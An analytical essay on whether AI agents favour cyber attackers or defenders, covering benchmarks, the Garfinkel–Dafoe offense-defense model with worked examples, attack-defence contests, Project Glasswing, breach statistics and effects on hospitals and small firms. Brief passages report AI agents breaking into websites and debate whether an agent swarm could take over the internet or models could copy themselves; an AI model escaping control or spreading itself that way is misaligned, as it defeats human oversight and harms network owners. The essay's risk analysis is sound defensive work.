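CAI's speed advantage over people is also less impressive than the headline figures. It completed 54 challenges 11 times as fast as humans overall, and the paper reports that it was 3,600 times as fast on some tasks. But two-thirds of the recorded human time, nearly ten days, went on challenges rated "very easy", and that figure probably includes time when nobody was working. Without the very easy challenges, CAI was only 3.8 times as fast. People were faster at three of the five levels of difficulty, including the two hardest, and in two categories, cryptography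 and exploiting compiled programs.

Sixteen of the paper's 18 authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and the specialised models it features. The paper's evidence from early 2026 supports the more modest claim that agents had become much cheaper than experts and faster at some tasks. The Zero Energy results from later in 2026 are stronger evidence that superhuman attack skill may be close, though AISI included no defenders in that test.

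### Whether specialised systems are enough

Many security specialists think the question of AGI is a distraction. Black Hat MEA's *Attackers don't need AGI* argues that speed alone changes the risk, and cites an agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition on real software and ranked in the top 5% of more than 400 teams. According to Martin, the NCSC noted in November that recent agent-driven attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. A guest commentary for RUSI compares AI with Metasploit and other hacking tools of the 2000s, which both attackers and serious defenders adopted while human skill still mattered.

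Most attacks in 2026 don't require a fully general system. A criminal who wants money from any of 1,200 websites doesn't need a tool that understands each victim. A hospital that has not installed last year's patches also gains little from preparing for AGI.

The comparison with Metasploit is weaker because Metasploit runs exploits that people have added to it, while the university agents found a flaw nobody had recorded. The best specialised systems, such as the 2025 DARPA finalists, now also depend on general models, and they use narrow tools for work that must be exact. That combination will probably remain useful even if AGI arrives, because narrow tools do such work reliably and cost little to run.

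People still disagree about how much of the connecting work needs a general system. Greig reports that Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit considers Cairn more significant than its better-known rival ARTEX because nobody designed it around security. Cairn can work on other kinds of problem, and it is less predictable because its makers did not prescribe the steps. The hospital's defenders can write a detection rule for a tool that always works in the same order, but if an intruder chooses a new order each time, they need a person or system that can work out what the intruder is trying to reach.

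## Do attackers or defenders gain more?

AI helps attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and specialists disagree about who benefits more. Some expect attackers to gain because they need only one flaw and can act without testing or permission. Others expect defenders to gain eventually because they own the software and can search it first. Many security professionals think familiar precautions can keep the change manageable. The evidence so far suggests large software makers are already gaining, while hospitals and many small firms are probably worse off.

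### Why attackers might gain

Guo, Potter and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because attackers can tolerate more failures. A criminal whose exploit fails can change it and try again, or move on to another victim. The agents that attacked 1,200 websites in September 2026 failed on about 92% of them and still broke into about 100 companies. A hospital could not rely on a defensive system with a failure rate near that, because one missed intruder may be enough to lose the patient records and one false alarm may shut down a ward's computers. The hospital therefore has to test and approve a new tool before using it, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

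Defensive tools can also help attackers. A program that finds flaws for repair also finds them for someone who wants to break in. Guo and colleagues call such overlaps "equivalence classes". Defenders can also use attackers' tools to test their own systems, so the overlap alone doesn't favour either side.

Slow patching is a stronger reason to think attackers gain more. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to apply a patch. That is much longer than the 39 days in Ko's figures from 2018, so hospitals may be unusually slow, or the two figures may measure different things. Either way, until a machine is patched, it stays open to attackers who have studied the patch.

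### Why defenders might gain

A software maker has the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. An attacker often has to work without the source code, and can no longer use a zero-day once somebody else reports it and users install the patch. Guo and colleagues accept that the advantage may gradually pass to defenders as AI learns to check patches and helps programmers prove that software is correct. Attackers would then have to spend much more to find each remaining flaw, and many attacks would no longer be profitable.

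Defenders also have advantages inside their own networks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side. One argument for attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one for defenders is that attackers must get past every defence. Both can be true. A criminal willing to target any hospital for money needs only one badly protected hospital out of hundreds, but must then get past each remaining barrier inside its network, and the hospital decides how many there are.

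### Why established controls might be enough

For *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed security specialists who think fears about AI have gone too far. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the risks seriously but rejects the reasoning that an AI able to hack everything could control everything. Matt Hartman, a former US cyber-security official, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and looking for unusual behaviour. He accepts that these controls somewhat reduce capability and speed.

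Many such controls work even if nobody knows which flaw the attacker has, and this is the best argument for them. Backups on disconnected disks survive an attack whether it comes through a zero-day or a stolen password. Another such control kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's main database.

Some of these specialists are responding to more extreme claims than the ones that matter to a hospital. Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, persist or escape the police. His objection is fair, but ordinary break-ins could still become much more common. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argues that Anthropic's best models could not copy themselves and run freely because they need specialised machines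 found only in data centres. His argument does not apply to criminals who deliberately run a smaller open-weight model on rented or stolen servers.

This view's main weakness is that controls protect only the organisations that use them. Even Hugging Face, with its skilled staff, had let several clusters share one powerful credential. A hospital with fewer specialists and older machines will find it harder to keep every control in place.

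### One hundred flaws

The arguments for attackers and for defenders may both be right, but at different times. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, analyse what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, the expected number of zero-days that the attacker acquires is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

where *N* is the total number of flaws, *A* is the number the attacker finds and *D* is the number the defender finds. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed.

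Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. On average, the attacker will have 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender missed. At *p* = 0.1, each side finds about ten flaws, mostly different ones, so the attacker has about nine that the defender missed. At *p* = 0.5, the attacker has 25. At *p* = 0.9, the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, and the number falls to nine. At *p* = 0.99, it is about one.

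Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can go round it, so finishing the wall makes the defender much more than twice as secure.

Even at *p* = 0.99 the defender is not safe. Each flaw has a 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 chance of being one that only the attacker found, so the chance that the attacker has at least one is

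1 − 0.9901¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But the attacker has to work much harder to find a usable zero-day as the defender fixes more flaws. If the defender has fixed 50 of the 100, the attacker has to find two flaws to expect one that is still usable. If the defender has fixed 90, the attacker has to find ten, and if the defender has fixed 99, all 100. Many criminals would choose another victim long before finding that many.

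### Unequal tools and overlapping discoveries

The example assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If the defender finds 90% of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker can expect to find only five that the defender missed. If the percentages are reversed, that number rises to 45. A head start for defenders, such as Project Glasswing's, gives them the advantage for a few months. A small company whose only programmer never scans the code is always at a disadvantage.

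The two sides may also find more of the same flaws than the model assumes. Suppose 50 of the flaws are easy and each side finds them with probability 0.9, while the other 50 are hard and each side finds them with probability 0.1. Each side still finds half the flaws on average, but the attacker finds an average of only nine that the defender misses, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that overlap favours the defender, although they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They suggest that the discoveries of highly optimised tools might overlap more than people's do.

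Guo and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that randomness in AI models could lead two users of the same model to different flaws, so that defenders fix one set while attackers exploit another. The 2025 DARPA contest offers a little evidence of overlap, since all seven finalists missed the same two flaws in curl. But when everyone misses the same flaws, defenders benefit only until a better model comes out. Whoever uses it first can then find those flaws.

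### New flaws

Real software does not have a fixed stock of flaws, because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 100 a year, and defenders find and fix a fraction *p* of all the flaws present each year. The number left after each year's search eventually settles at

100 × (1 − *p*) / *p*,

which is 100 if defenders find half the flaws each year and about 11 if they find 90%.

AI could raise the number of new flaws by helping people write more code. If programmers added 300 flaws a year, 33 would remain at a 90% discovery rate. Defenders would have to find more than 96% each year to get back to 11. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly state that a lasting defensive advantage requires defenders to find a large majority of the flaws and to do so faster than new ones appear.

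AI-written code may also have more or fewer flaws per line than human code. Guo and colleagues cite tests in which both commercial and open-weight models often wrote vulnerable code. Stronger models did so more often, because they were better at understanding and carrying out the tasks. Those tests used models from early 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about code written in late 2026. A company can also have AI search new code for flaws before releasing it, so that many of them never reach customers. This is one of defenders' clearest advantages, but only where someone runs the search and acts on the results.

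### Fixes that nobody has installed

The most problematic assumption is that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. If the hospital has installed only a share *q* of the available fixes, the attacker expects to have 100*p*(1 − *pq*) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All fixes installed | 90% installed | Half installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
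| 0.9 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

If half the fixes or fewer are installed, better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker, and defenders never gain the later advantage. A hospital that installed fixes at a steady rate, with an average wait of 471 days, would have about 17% of them in place after 90 days and 54% after a year.

The table also understates the risk to the defender, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers can use every flaw that has a published fix the hospital has not installed, the figure for *p* = 0.5 with half the fixes installed rises from 37.5 to 50.

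To break in, an attacker with a usable flaw must still reach the affected service. If nine in ten of the affected services cannot be reached from the internet, an attacker outside the network can start with only a tenth of these flaws. Established controls help most here, because they make each remaining flaw less useful to an attacker even if defenders never find it.

The model also leaves out deception such as phishing, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future research. A maker can fix a software flaw in every copy, but teaching one billing clerk to recognise a false login page does not protect the next clerk. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile attacks on a ship, more missiles on both sides probably always help the attacker, because the defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors. More effort on both sides may likewise help phishers while staff log in with passwords. If the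 hospital issued security keys that work only with its real login page, a stolen password would no longer be enough to log in.

### Evidence on marginal risk

Guo and colleagues assessed marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what attackers could already do. They divided attacks on computer systems into seven steps and defence into five, then rated AI's effect on each step from "no demonstrated effect" to large-scale real-world use. AI use was most advanced in attacks on people. They cite a 135% rise in social engineering, or manipulating people into helping an attacker, after ChatGPT became popular. In one case, fraudsters in Hong Kong used a fake video of a finance chief to steal $25 million. The rise does not prove that AI caused the extra attacks, since other things changed during the same period.

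For attacks on software, they found mostly laboratory demonstrations and a few real cases. They found that defenders were already using AI to help test software and detect attacks, but found no work on using it to install fixes. This supports their claim that attackers would gain first, although the claim rests more on reasoning than on measured harm.

Much of their evidence about models' abilities is now out of date, but later events support their reasoning about patches. They described attackers who turn new patches into exploits, and exploit_agent later did this automatically.

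### Evidence from contests

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence directly in 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Result for the 46 teams | Share |
|---|---|
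| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Defence looks much easier than attack, by a statistically significant margin, if patching one flaw counts as success. Under stricter criteria for success, the defenders' lead disappears, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. The defending agents often broke one thing while fixing another, for example by changing remote-login settings that were not at fault.

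Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later wrote that this study "empirically" refutes the view that AI helps attackers more. That claim is too strong. Four of its authors also worked on the original study, where they wrote that the findings may not apply in all settings. Finding no significant difference also does not show that the sides are equal. Under the strictest test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defence to about 30 points for attack.

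The contest also removed many of the defenders' usual difficulties. The defending agents had full administrator access from the start, and they didn't have to wait for a patch to be approved or for a time when a ward could spare its computers. The attackers had only a network address and 15 minutes, while even the fastest successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took more than five hours. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that 40–50% of similar 20-minute matches ended in ties and that attacks rarely succeeded. Those matches also used 2025 models, so they probably understate what attackers can do now.

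### Evidence from real software

The best evidence that defenders have gained comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026 and compares 13 American organisations that had Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not use it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American organisations more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They did not take longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported.

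Outside researchers also changed where they looked. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese makers. Part of the 57% drop may be the continuation of an earlier decline. Still, if skilled people move to neglected software, companies without the model can benefit from it indirectly.

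The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed vulnerabilities within a month. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, a result Mosk calls suggestive but not established. Mosk found no detectable change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities at the Glasswing firms relative to other large non-Chinese companies. A firm that discloses 200 flaws instead of 100 halves its exploited share even if attackers use the same two flaws.

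In terms of the 100-flaw example, the firms may have removed many flaws that attackers had not found. That would be useful because attackers with better models would probably have found some of them later. But it is not yet evidence that the firms' customers suffered fewer attacks. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months, so any reduction may take longer to appear. Mosk's data also do not show whether customers installed the fixes.

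### Breaches and repair times

Records of actual breaches are less encouraging, though they are older. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the 19 years of the company's annual breach report, exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate Mythos Preview and the attacks of autumn 2026. The share of breaches that began with an exploit would also rise if attackers used stolen passwords less often, even if the number of such breaches stayed the same.

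The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* uses the same Verizon report to argue that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. The median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, and the time to resolve them fully rose from 32 days to 43. The centre also says that the backlog of reports has forced some bug-reporting programmes, including curl's, to close. These figures are closer to the table above than to the version of the model in which defenders fix every flaw at once. Most of the data predate the latest AI models, so AI did not create the problem, though it may have made it worse.

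### Several meanings of "balance"

Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance between attack and defence than to ask which has the advantage, but finds no single answer to either question. The "balance" can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, how much influence a threat gives one country over another, or how much inconvenience defenders have to accept, such as staff having to remember thirty passwords even in a year without any attacks.

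These measures can move in different directions. Suppose the hospital suffers two break-ins this year, costing $5 million each. Next year it suffers six, but each costs only $1 million because the hospital has bought disconnected backups. The number of break-ins has tripled, which on its own would suggest that attackers had gained, but the total damage has fallen from $10 million to $6 million. If the backups cost $3 million, the hospital is still $1 million better off.

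Spending is particularly hard to use as a measure. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of up to a million. A state's attack on a protected laboratory has little in common with a criminal's attack on a random website, so a hospital would learn almost nothing from the average of their costs. Lohn also separates the types of attacker and defender, because AI will affect them differently.

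### Large software makers, hospitals and small firms

The likely effect also differs between the present transition, in which attackers' tools are improving faster than many organisations can repair their systems, and the long run. Only the table's entries about the transition have much direct evidence behind them.

| Defender | During the transition | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Large software maker | Probably gains | Probably gains most, if it finds flaws faster than it adds them |
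| Hospital | Probably loses | Could gain, if it can install fixes quickly and replace old equipment |
| Small firm | Probably loses if it runs its own systems | Could gain through its suppliers, but depends on them |

A large software maker fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model best. It owns its code, can afford to search it repeatedly, and has engineers to write patches. Mosk's results suggest the Glasswing firms are already using these advantages. They can also stop many flaws from reaching customers by searching before release. But they still face attacks on their own staff and networks, and their customers remain exposed until the patches are in place.

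The hospital owns almost none of the software it uses. It benefits from a software maker's search for flaws only when it installs the fix. During the transition, each month of delay will probably expose it to more attacks. Removing unneeded systems from the internet, dividing its network and keeping disconnected backups would help it more than buying another tool that finds flaws.

In the long run, the hospital's position depends on whether AI increases the share of fixes installed as well as the number of flaws found. Present AI systems have mainly found more flaws. A fully general system could help test each patch with the record system, write the missing documentation and plan the work around the wards, which might cut delays from months to days. If it were only better at finding flaws, and the hospital still installed half the fixes, attackers would probably gain under the model.

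A small firm has fewer machines but also fewer people to protect them. It used to have some protection because attacking it was less profitable. A criminal who can expect to make $500 from a firm would lose money by spending $2,000 of an expert's time on breaking in, but would profit if AI agents can do it for $50, roughly what each break-in cost in the September attack on 1,200 websites. According to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*, small organisations made up 96% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data. This does not mean that each small firm was at greater risk than a large one. If 99% of all organisations were small, for example, a large organisation would be about four times as likely to be a victim.

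Small firms may benefit from AI more easily than hospitals in the long run. A shop that does its accounts and e-mail through a web browser has little software of its own to patch, and its suppliers can fix their services without the owner doing anything. But the owner depends on the suppliers' security. The share of breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose from 30% to 48% in a year. A shop owner can choose a supplier that fixes its software quickly, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep a copy of the accounts that the supplier's system cannot delete.
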